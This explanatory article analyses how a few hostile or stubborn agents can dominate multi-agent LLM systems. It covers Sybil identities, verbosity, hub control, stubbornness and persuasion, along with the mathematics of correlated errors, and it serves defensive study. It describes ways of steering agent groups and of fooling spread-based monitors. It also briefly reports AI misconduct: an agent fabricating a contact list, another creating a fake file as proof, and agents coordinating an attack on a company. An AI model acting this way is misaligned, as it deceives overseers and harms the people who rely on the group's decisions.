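# How a few hostile agents can dominate a multi-agent AI system and narrow its inputs

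## How AI agents combine their inputs, and how a few can come to dominate

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal in a loop. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from simpler uses of language models. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose messages or answers affect one another or a shared result.

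People build multi-agent systems for much the same reasons that they form committees. Several agents can divide up a large job, look at a question from different sides and catch errors that one agent would miss. The system then needs a combining rule to turn their answers into one, such as a majority vote, an average, or the judgement of one agent that reads what the others wrote. Even when the rule gives every agent the same weight, a few agents, sometimes a single one, can settle the result because the others copy them or defer to them.

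### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is an independent vote. An insurer might have five agents read the same claim, each marking it genuine or suspicious, and then follow the majority. No agent sees another's answer before giving its own, so a hostile agent has little influence beyond its own vote.

In a multi-round debate, agents read one another's answers and can revise their own. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents, describes a typical procedure. An odd number of agents first answer independently. If more than half give the same answer, that answer wins. Otherwise, each agent receives the question again, along with the answers and reasoning from the previous round, and may adopt another agent's answer or propose a new one. Each distinct answer is listed only once, so an answer backed by one agent appears as often as an answer backed by three. *Stance Entropy and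 Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested debates in which three, five or seven agents spoke in turn for up to five rounds, with at most five sentences per turn. A company could use such a debate to investigate a network failure, with one agent starting from the server logs and another from recent software updates.

Many products use a lead agent that consults others. For example, a traveller might ask one assistant to plan a trip to Sydney, and that assistant asks other agents about flights, hotels and visas, then writes the itinerary itself. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, study a simpler version in which a lead agent reads the answers and reasons of five peers in random order and then decides alone. How much each peer counts depends on how the lead agent's model responds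 to the text it reads, since no formula sets the weights.

On an open platform, anyone's agent may post. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best-known example. A shopping agent might check a seller by reading what other agents have written about past purchases. Often the only rule for combining posts is a running score or a feed, and no one vouches for the participants.

### Hostile, compromised, faulty and stubborn agents

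A hostile agent works against the group's purpose. Its owner may have built it for that, as when a seller sends out agents to praise its own goods. It may also be an honest agent that an attacker has taken over, called a compromised agent. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can steer an agent through its prompt but cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or change which agents communicate with each other. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), the compromised debater's prompt tells it to commit to a plausible wrong answer, give brief reasons for it and skip any checking or hedging.

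A faulty agent can do harm without hostile intent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found it took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though humans kept telling them there was nothing to find.

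A stubborn agent keeps its position whatever the others say. It may be hostile, mistaken or right. An agent that refuses to drop a valid legal objection, for example, is stubborn but useful. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used a single setting to control stubbornness. Camps with a high setting stayed at the extremes and the pliable agents settled between them, although none of the agents were designed to be hostile.

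All these agents can look the same in a transcript, repeating a confident claim that others gradually adopt, and the text does not show their intent. Reid and colleagues argue that agents in open settings lose the ability to tell a coordination failure from an attack. They point to WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, where agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although competent human players find the game roughly balanced. A bad result also does not prove that an attacker was present. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy without any hostile agent, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

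A change of answer is weak evidence of influence, so counting every change as persuasion will overstate a dominant agent's effect. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of the model GPT-4o on questions where they disagreed, and included a control condition in which each agent reconsidered with no information about its peers. Agents changed their answers in 37% of cases in the control condition. Among the cases where the answer had not changed in that condition, agents switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing their peers' responses, and some of those switches corrected a mistake.

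### Five routes to dominance

In a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities that pass for independent participants, which gives it more influence over a system that counts each participant equally. Reid and colleagues compare this to hired reviewers inflating a product's score in an online shop. They also report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. That is close to 90 agents per known owner, which shows how easily one person can create many agents, though it does not show that the owners meant to deceive anyone. Tying each identity to a verified person would weaken the attack.

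When there are no votes to count, an agent can gain influence by writing more. A lead agent reads its peers' contributions as one long document, and a longer contribution fills more of it. Ko and colleagues gave a single hostile peer between one sentence and three paragraphs to argue for a wrong answer, and the lead agent's accuracy fell as the argument grew. A length limit prevents this. The hostile debater in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* has the same text limit as everyone else, so any influence it gains must come from something other than the amount it writes.

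An agent in a central position controls what others see. If every message passes through one agent, that agent can drop or rephrase any of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents can come to hold such positions without anyone planning it, for instance because other AI systems prefer to deal with them. How much position matters is in dispute. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) concluded that the pattern of connections is a poor guide to how a population of agents behaves, and that the choice of model and the wording of the prompts determine the result. That finding concerns how opinions spread through a population, not how a lead agent with the final say affects the outcome.

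An agent can also gain influence by refusing to change its position. If every other agent gives a little ground in each round, the discussion can drift towards the one that never does. Abedini and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that a single agent can take over a group if it is both highly stubborn and persuasive. Stubbornness alone may only cause deadlock. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making a tenth of the population stubborn moved the average final opinion by at most 0.15 on the study's scale, but with one small model it cut the share of runs that ended in agreement from 90.7% to 16.7%.

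A persuasive agent can dominate a group without being in the majority or holding a special position. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, showed that one agent designed to persuade can significantly change a debating group's conclusion; Reid and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 10 to 40 percentage points. Ko and colleagues found that hostile peers running on more capable models did more damage, and that appeals to credibility or logic could add to it. Persuasion is hard to block because the ability to make a convincing case also makes an honest agent worth consulting.

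### Biased and brittle outcomes

Input diversity is the range of facts, arguments and independent judgements that reach the group's decision. Seven agents that read different documents bring more of it than seven that read the same one. Seven copies of one model bring less diversity than they seem to. The Gradient Institute warned regulators in *scaling sameness* that querying several copies of a model does not provide the independent verification it appears to. The effective number of inputs measures this diversity as the number of equally weighted, independent inputs whose average would be as steady as that of the group's actual inputs.

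Bias and brittleness are separate faults. An outcome is biased when something shifts it systematically in one direction, and brittle when a change in a few inputs or in the conditions makes it flip or fail.

Suppose a bank has seven agents review each loan application and decide by majority vote. The agents run on models from different makers and examine different documents, but the bank's instructions to all seven overstate the risk of lending to freelancers. All seven then vote to refuse creditworthy freelancers. Each refusal is biased, yet it would stand even if any three votes changed or the application were reworded.

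Now suppose the bank corrects its instructions, but six of the agents adopt whatever the first one concludes. The first agent is honest but a little careless. Over a thousand applications, its mistakes favour the applicant about as often as the bank, so there is no bias. Yet each outcome is brittle because it depends on one agent's reading of one file. A single misread figure can turn seven approvals into seven refusals, and the mistake can't be detected from the tally because the votes are unanimous in both cases.

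If a hostile agent holds the first seat, the bank has both faults. Its verdicts lean towards whatever the attacker wants, and they change as soon as someone replaces that one agent.

### How risk assessments classify the problem

Three expert assessments place these dangers within wider lists of what can go wrong among agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They consider only systems that a single organisation controls throughout, which leaves out attackers, and they describe six failure modes:

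- cascading reliability failures, where agents build on one another's mistakes;
- communication failures between agents;
- monoculture collapse, where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- conformity bias, where agents reinforce an error instead of checking it;
- deficient theory of mind, where agents misjudge what the others know or intend;
- mixed motives, where each agent pursues its own target at the group's expense.

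Monoculture collapse and conformity bias are most directly relevant to dominance. The Gradient Institute team illustrates conformity bias with an imagined panel of agents planning a product launch. One agent that strongly favours social-media campaigns speaks early, and the others go along with it. Without any attack, the panel loses most of its options, including trade shows and business partnerships.

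Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and add seven risk factors. Dominance falls mainly under two of those factors, network effects and multi-agent security. Their discussion of network effects includes a small experiment on loss of content, in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

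In the Australian government's August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by who is in a position to act: systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. False consensus, where agents settle on a shared wrong answer, appears even in the first tier. Reid and colleagues attribute it to the correlated errors of similar models and the tendency of agents to agree with one another. Sybil attacks and "substrate capture" belong to the open tier. In substrate capture, a few agents gain outsized influence over shared infrastructure, such as a reputation system, and use it to entrench themselves.

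The Gradient Institute produced two of these three assessments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all three were independent. All three are expert analyses, and none measures how often a few agents take over a working system. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report* that most of the dynamics in its taxonomy had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Anderson cited real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, including a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.

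Incidents like these show that a danger is real but not how often it occurs, and there is little to count so far. Reid and colleagues concluded from talks with a selection of companies that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception. The tests that developers publish with new models also rarely cover groups of agents, according to Anderson.

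## What a group loses when inputs are hostile or copied

Of the four arrangements, the independent vote should be the hardest for a few agents to dominate, and the mathematics behind it is the oldest. It can still fail if some votes are hostile, or if some repeat the same mistake, which leaves the group with fewer independent judgements than votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of a correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind all theorems of this kind. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each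 voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

Voters are independent in the strict sense if, once we know the right answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make the others' mistakes any more or less likely. Voters kept in separate rooms can still fail this condition. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all judge from the same evidence, so a misleading exhibit can mislead all of them. A misleading file can likewise mislead all seven agents that read it.

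If seven agents vote on whether an insurance claim is genuine, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. This is the chance of at least four correct votes, found by adding the chances of exactly four (22.7%), five (31.8%), six (24.7%) and seven (8.2%).

If one of the seven agents always votes for the wrong answer, four of the six honest agents must be right to outvote it, and the majority's accuracy drops to 74.4%. With two hostile agents, four of the five honest agents must be right, which happens 52.8% of the time. With three, all four honest agents must be right, which happens 24.0% of the time. So two hostile votes out of seven make the panel less reliable than any one of its honest members alone. If those two agents were removed, the majority of the remaining five would be right 83.7% of the time.

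Enlarging a group helps only if the hostile share is small enough. In a large group with independent errors, correct votes stay in the majority as long as the honest share multiplied by the honest agents' accuracy exceeds one half. At 70% accuracy, the hostile share must stay below two sevenths, or about 29%. The panel with two hostile members is exactly at that limit, so enlarging it in the same proportions moves its accuracy closer to 50%. If honest agents were right 90% of the time, the group could withstand a hostile share of up to 44%.

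These figures describe the worst case, since an agent must know the right answer to always vote wrong. A simpler attacker might vote "genuine" on every claim. Its votes would reduce the group's accuracy only on fraudulent claims, biasing the group's decisions toward "genuine".

### The effective number of inputs

The loss from shared mistakes is harder to see than the loss from hostile votes, but it can be calculated. Suppose a group averages its inputs with weights that add up to 1, every input's error has the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. Let S be the sum of the squared weights. The variance of the average's error is S + ρ(1 − S) times the variance of a single input's error. The first term comes from the individual errors, and the second comes from the correlation between them.

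An average of n independent, equally weighted inputs has 1/n of the variance of one. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of inputs:

effective number = 1/(S + ρ(1 − S))

For seven equally weighted agents, S is 1/7. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 1/(0.143 + 0.257), or 2.5, so the average of all seven is no steadier than the average of two or three independent agents. When all weights are equal, the formula reduces to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) borrows from survey statistics.

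Recruiting more agents soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 and a hundred count as 3.3. No number of them can take the figure past 1/ρ, which here is 3.33. *Odds Law* gives a starker example, in which a thousand voters whose errors correlate at only 0.1 count as about ten. (*Odds Law* (2026) is a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable.)

Unequal weights reduce the effective number of inputs further. If a lead agent gives half its attention to one peer and splits the rest evenly among six others, the seven inputs count as 3.4 even with independent errors, and as 2.0 at ρ = 0.3. Copies have a similar effect. If one owner runs three of the seven identities and all three give the same answer, the group has only five distinct inputs, one of which carries three sevenths of the weight. These count as 3.8 if the errors are otherwise independent, and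 as 2.1 at ρ = 0.3.

A group's average can vary little and still be wrong. Scott Page of the University of Michigan splits a group's expected squared error into three parts: the square of its average bias, the average variance divided by n, and the average covariance (the overlap between errors) multiplied by (n − 1)/n. If every input has the same variance, the last two parts add up to that variance divided by the effective number. The bias part does not depend on the number of inputs. A hostile agent that pushes in one direction adds to the bias, so a high effective number does not protect against it.

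*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a majority vote among agents with correlated errors as a vote among a smaller "effective number" of independent agents. For seven agents with 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.3, the approximation gives a majority-vote accuracy of about 75%. Moderate overlap among honest agents therefore lowers this panel's accuracy nearly as much as one hostile member would if the agents' errors were independent.

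The two kinds of loss do not simply add up. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, describes a correlated jury in which all members share the same chance of being right, and that chance varies from case to case. Applying that model to the honest agents in the seven-member panel gives the right-hand column below.

| Hostile members out of seven | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, honest errors correlated at 0.3 |
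|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 40.3% |

The correlated panel starts out worse but falls more slowly as hostile members are added, and with two or more it does better than the independent panel. A hostile minority wins by exploiting cases in which one or two honest agents make a mistake. When honest mistakes cluster on the same cases, fewer cases have only one or two mistakes. This doesn't justify using copies, because the correlated panel has already lost 12 points with no hostile members.

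A ceiling on the effective number does not necessarily limit accuracy. *Odds Law* shows that the error rate of a majority vote in a very large group equals the share of cases in which the shared factor pulls members' accuracy below one half. If that never happens, correlation only slows the approach to certainty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model the shared factor as a bell curve, so some cases always fool most of the members. In their model, a majority vote among infinitely many agents that are each right 80% of the time still errs on about 14% of cases when the correlation of the underlying judgements is 0.6.

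### Spread and error

Votes between two options hide how far apart the agents are. Numerical estimates show it, and the spread is tempting as a measure of diversity because anyone can compute it without knowing the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the identity that connects the two:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

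Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The proof splits each member's error into the member's difference from the group's mean and the mean's difference from the truth. When the squared errors are averaged, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean sum to zero.

Because of the minus sign, more variance means less group error when the members' average error stays the same. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a philosophy blog post, warns that adding diversity can often raise the average error as well. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the identity. The group must be right if every member's error is zero, but no amount of variance guarantees that.

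A hostile estimate can make the spread of a group's answers misleading. For example, five agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and answer 80, 90, 105, 115 and 120. An attacker then takes over the first agent and makes it answer 160. The other four read that answer, and each moves halfway towards it.

| Stage | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Median |
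|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest estimates | 102 | 230 | 226 | 4 | 105 |
| 160 replaces 80 | 118 | 870 | 546 | 324 | 115 |
| Others move halfway to 160 | 139 | 1,657.5 | 136.5 | 1,521 | 137.5 |

At first the errors of the five honest agents nearly cancel, and the group misses by only 2. The hostile estimate more than doubles the variance and raises the group's squared error from 4 to 324. A monitor that scored spread as healthy would record this as an improvement. After the persuasion, every distance from 160 has halved, so the variance falls to a quarter of that peak, but the squared error rises to 1,521. A monitor that scored agreement as healthy would record this as an improvement too, so spread by itself does not measure useful diversity.

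The median, or middle estimate, is a common defence against extreme values, but here its protection depends on when the group takes it. Before the hostile agent persuades the others, the median is 115, which is off by 15, while the mean is off by 18. Afterwards the median is 137.5, hardly better than the mean of 139, because the honest estimates near the middle have moved too. Collecting the answers before anyone reads the hostile one would reduce the median's error by 22.5 points, whereas switching from mean to median after the discussion reduces the error by 1.5.

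### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several groups have now measured ρ, the correlation between errors, for language models. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Over 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

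Some of these items are ambiguous, and a model that departs from the human majority may have a defensible reading, but ambiguity does not fully explain the overlap. On the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The correlation between models depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) drew on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers and found average correlations of 0.53 in mathematics, 0.27 in programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. The averages were 0.46 and 0.38 on two broader sets of questions. A realistic range for different models is therefore roughly 0.25 to 0.55, and seven equally weighted agents in that range count as about 1.6 to 2.8 independent agents.

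Copies of one model do much worse. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model, which makes seven copies worth about 1.2 independent answers. *Unanimously Bullish* found a correlation of 0.96, which makes three calls worth about 1.03.

Some published figures look higher because they measure something else. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. That is a rate of agreement, so it does not belong in the formula. Li and Hai analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models and found a correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different developers. However, this is a latent correlation, which is estimated for the continuous judgements behind the yes-or-no votes and is usually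 much higher than the ordinary correlation. For Chen's mathematics questions, the latent correlation was 0.78 and the ordinary one was 0.53.

Correlations between forecast errors need similar care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster always said 40% and another always said 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they shared no insight or blind spot.

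Using models from several developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 when both models came from the same developer's family and at 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed less, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

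Two reviewers with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). At error rates of 10% and 5%, independent reviewers both accept 0.5% of false claims, while reviewers with ρ = 0.3 both accept about 2.5%. Both terms depend on the error rates, so a more diverse second reviewer may offer no benefit if it errs more often.

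The developer's name is also a poor guide to which models overlap. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies and correlated at 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. The two studies scored different things, and the contrast suggests that a group has to measure overlap on its own kind of work.

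Mixing models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. When the models differed in quality, weaker models outvoted stronger ones. On the harder question set, majority votes among three models averaged 10 points below the best of the three. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with more models. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best one, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

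Using better models may not reduce this overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models' errors overlapped more, even across developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Unfamiliar questions also seem to increase the overlap. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the correlation between six models' squared forecasting errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events.

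Even an accurate ρ doesn't show how often every model fails at once, which is the worst case. Chen proves that with three or more models, groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members are wrong together. On one set of mathematics questions, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when the models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, they all failed the same ten.

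If every member is wrong, no rule that picks among their answers can produce the right one, and the vote count may not reveal the error. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The Gradient Institute advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign.

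## How one stubborn agent can pull a discussion

The correlations above come from models that answered alone. When agents read one another's answers and revise their own, each final answer is a blend of several first answers, and a stubborn agent's first answer can make up most of the blend. Statisticians and sociologists have modelled this process in human groups since the 1950s. Their models give each agent's first answer a weight in the group's final answer, so the formula for the effective number of inputs also applies to discussions.

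### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a rule for experts who want to agree on a common estimate. Each expert assigns a weight to every member's estimate, including their own, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, every expert replaces their estimate with the weighted average of the previous round's estimates. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea to the social psychologist French, who used a simpler version to measure how much power each member has over a group.

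Their tutorial includes an example with three agents in a line. Each end agent gives equal weight to its own estimate and the middle agent's, and the middle agent gives equal weight to all three. Suppose the end agents price a repair at $100 and the middle agent prices it at $170. After one round, the end agents' estimates rise to $135 and the middle agent's falls to $123. After two rounds they are at $129 and $131, and they settle at $130. A simple average of the first estimates would be $123. The final figure is higher because the middle agent's first estimate gets three sevenths of the weight, while each end agent's gets two sevenths.

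These final weights measure influence. An agent's influence is the sum of contributions from everyone who listens to it, including itself. Each listener contributes its own influence multiplied by the weight it gives the agent. An agent therefore gains most from the trust of influential agents. Google used much the same principle to rank web pages.

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows when this kind of averaging leads a large group to the truth. The agents start with independent estimates scattered around the true value. As the group grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. If one agent keeps a fixed share of the influence, the group's final opinion includes that share of the agent's initial error, however many others join.

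If the agents' errors are independent, the effective number of inputs is 1/S, where S is the sum of the squared influence weights. S is at most the largest weight and at least its square, so the effective number of inputs grows without limit exactly when the largest weight shrinks to zero.

Suppose more agents join the line of three, each connected only to the middle agent, which becomes a hub. If every agent still gives equal weight to itself and its neighbours, the hub's influence in a group of n is n/(3n − 2). That is 43% with three agents, 37% with seven and still 33% with a thousand. Measured by the sum of squared influences, influence among the thousand agents is as concentrated as it would be among about nine equally influential agents.

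A small group can keep a discussion from reaching an accurate answer, just as a single hub can, if everyone else pays attention to it directly or through intermediaries. Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly a group approaches agreement is unrelated to whether it reaches the truth, so quick agreement among agents is no evidence that they are right.

Even when influence is spread evenly across a group of language models, correlated errors limit the effective number of inputs. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) describes another limit, which applies when only some agents start with information. An informed agent's weight then depends on how much of the network forms its opinion from that agent's signal, and the group's final opinion may reflect only a fraction of what its members knew.

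### Capture by an agent that never moves

In DeGroot's model, a stubborn agent is one that gives all its weight to its own opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if its opinion reaches every other agent, directly or through others, the whole group ends up with that opinion.

If six honest agents in a group of seven give equal weight to all seven members, and the seventh never changes its answer, the honest agents' average moves one seventh of the remaining distance towards the stubborn agent's answer in each round. It has covered 54% of the distance after five rounds, 79% after ten and 95% after twenty. The honest agents keep moving because their first answers enter the calculation only once and every later round dilutes them.

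Trusting the stubborn agent less slows the honest agents' drift toward its position but doesn't stop it. If they gave it a twentieth of their weight, they would cover 40% of the distance in ten rounds instead of 79%. Limiting the number of rounds therefore protects fully pliable agents, because each extra round moves them closer to the attacker's position. If two stubborn agents hold opposing positions, a pliable agent that trusts them equally settles halfway between them, and the group never agrees.

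Any steady push has this effect, even if no agent is behind it. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, groups of 20 very pliable agents started with an average belief of 0.50, on a scale from one stance to its opposite. The groups reached consensus with all four models, at 0.50 and 0.44 with two OpenAI models, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The messages distorted the speakers' stances slightly in one direction, and the distortion accumulated because the agents believed whatever they heard.

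### Staying attached to a first opinion

In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) changed DeGroot's model so that whatever shaped a person's first opinion keeps influencing that person in every round. Each person's final opinion is still a weighted average of the group's first opinions, but different people can end up with different averages. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which this continuing influence goes to zero.

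Abedini and colleagues, whose work appeared at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, applied the model to groups of language-model agents. In their version, each agent updates its opinion like this:

new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of peers' opinions]

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its first opinion, and α is its inertia, or reluctance to leave its current opinion. Both lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, for example, the agent's new opinion is 25% its first opinion, 37.5% its current opinion and 37.5% its peers' opinions.

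When the discussion settles, the new opinion equals the current one, so the current opinion drops out of the equation. The first opinion and the peers' opinions remain in the ratio 25 to 37.5, or 40% to 60%. That 60% is the peer pull, written ψ. In general:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − α + γα)

With no attachment (γ = 0), the peer pull ψ equals 1 whatever the inertia α, so an agent that is only slow to change its mind will still give way completely. With some attachment, more inertia reduces the peer pull a lot. At γ = 0.25, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts ψ from 0.6 to 0.23.

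Attachment prevents capture because an agent's first opinion is counted again in every round. The further the agent drifts from that opinion, the more strongly it is pulled back, until this pull balances the pull from its peers. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four agents that start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, where the agent at 0.6 never moves. Without attachment, all four end at 0.6. When the other three keep between a fifth and three tenths of their weight on their first opinions, they move a long way towards the stubborn agent but still disagree, ending at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

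*Bayesian Belief Layer* tested the mechanism by removing it. In groups with stubborn camps, the final beliefs had a variance of 0.053 with the pull towards the first belief and about 0.0001, or near-consensus, without it. However, the researchers programmed the updating rule themselves and used the language models only to write and interpret the messages. The experiment confirms that the mechanism still works when agents communicate in ordinary language, but it can't show that language models update this way on their own.

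### The hostile agent's share of the outcome

Abedini and colleagues used the model to calculate how much of a group's outcome a single hostile agent controls. They assumed that the attacker never changes its opinion and that all the honest agents have the same peer pull ψ. The outcome is the plain average of everyone's final opinions, including the attacker's. The attacker's share, r, is the weight of its initial opinion in that average.

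The share depends on the network structure and on w, the fraction of its attention to peers that an honest agent gives the attacker. Abedini and colleagues compared two structures. In a fully connected group, everyone reads everyone. In a star, all messages pass through a hub, and the attacker may be either the hub or one of the agents at the edge. For N agents, the shares are:

- attacker at the hub: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N
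- attacker in a fully connected group: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψw/(N[1 − ψ(1 − w)])
- attacker at the edge: r = 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ]/(N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)])

The 1/N at the start of each formula is the attacker's own place in the average. The rest is its influence on the others.

Suppose there are seven agents, ψ is 0.6 and every agent divides its attention equally, so that w is one sixth wherever an honest agent has a choice of whom to listen to. When the attacker is at the hub, it is the only peer the six honest agents hear. Each honest agent's final opinion is 60% the attacker's and 40% its own first opinion. Averaged over all seven agents, the attacker's share is (1 + 6 × 0.6)/7, so it controls about 66% of the outcome. The hub formula doesn't contain w because the attacker has no competition for attention.

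In the fully connected group, let h be the attacker's weight in an honest agent's final opinion. The agent takes in the attacker's view directly and through honest peers who have already moved, so h = ψ[w + (1 − w)h] = 0.2. Half of that weight comes from the attacker's own messages and half from peers. The attacker's share of the outcome is (1 + 6 × 0.2)/7, or about 31%.

When the attacker is at the edge, it can reach the other agents only through an honest hub. The attacker's opinion makes up 14% of the hub's final opinion and 9% of each of the other five agents' opinions, for a total share of about 22%.

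Much of the hub's power comes from its position. An honest hub that was only as stubborn as the other agents would still control 41% of the outcome. Refusing to change its opinion raises the hub's share to 66%.

An attacker outside the hub can gain by winning more attention, which is how persuasiveness enters the model. In the fully connected group, its share passes one half when

w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ)/(Nψ)

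For the seven agents, that is about 48% of each honest agent's attention to its peers, nearly three times an equal share. An attacker at the edge of this group can't pass one half, since its share is only 49% even with the hub's undivided attention.

When a lead agent writes the answer itself, the answer depends only on its own opinion, not on the group's average. If the lead agent listens to all six advisers equally, one hostile adviser controls 14% of the answer. That adviser would need about 76% of the lead agent's attention to control more than half.

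The shares also give the effective number of inputs. When the attacker is the hub, its first answer has 66% of the weight and each of the six honest answers has 5.7%. S is then 0.45, so the seven agents count as about 2.2 inputs even if their errors are independent. With an honest hub, they would count as 4.4.

In the fully connected group, the effective number is still 5.6 with the attacker present, even though the attacker's choice makes up nearly a third of the result.

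Adding honest agents reduces the influence of an attacker that has to compete for attention. With 20 agents instead of seven, the attacker's share of the outcome falls from 31% to 12% in the fully connected group and from 22% to 8% at the edge. At the hub it only falls from 66% to 62%, and it can never drop below ψ. The reduction also depends on peers giving the attacker less of their attention as the group grows. If an attacker in a fully connected group kept 48% of its peers' attention, it would still control about 42% of the outcome however large the group became.

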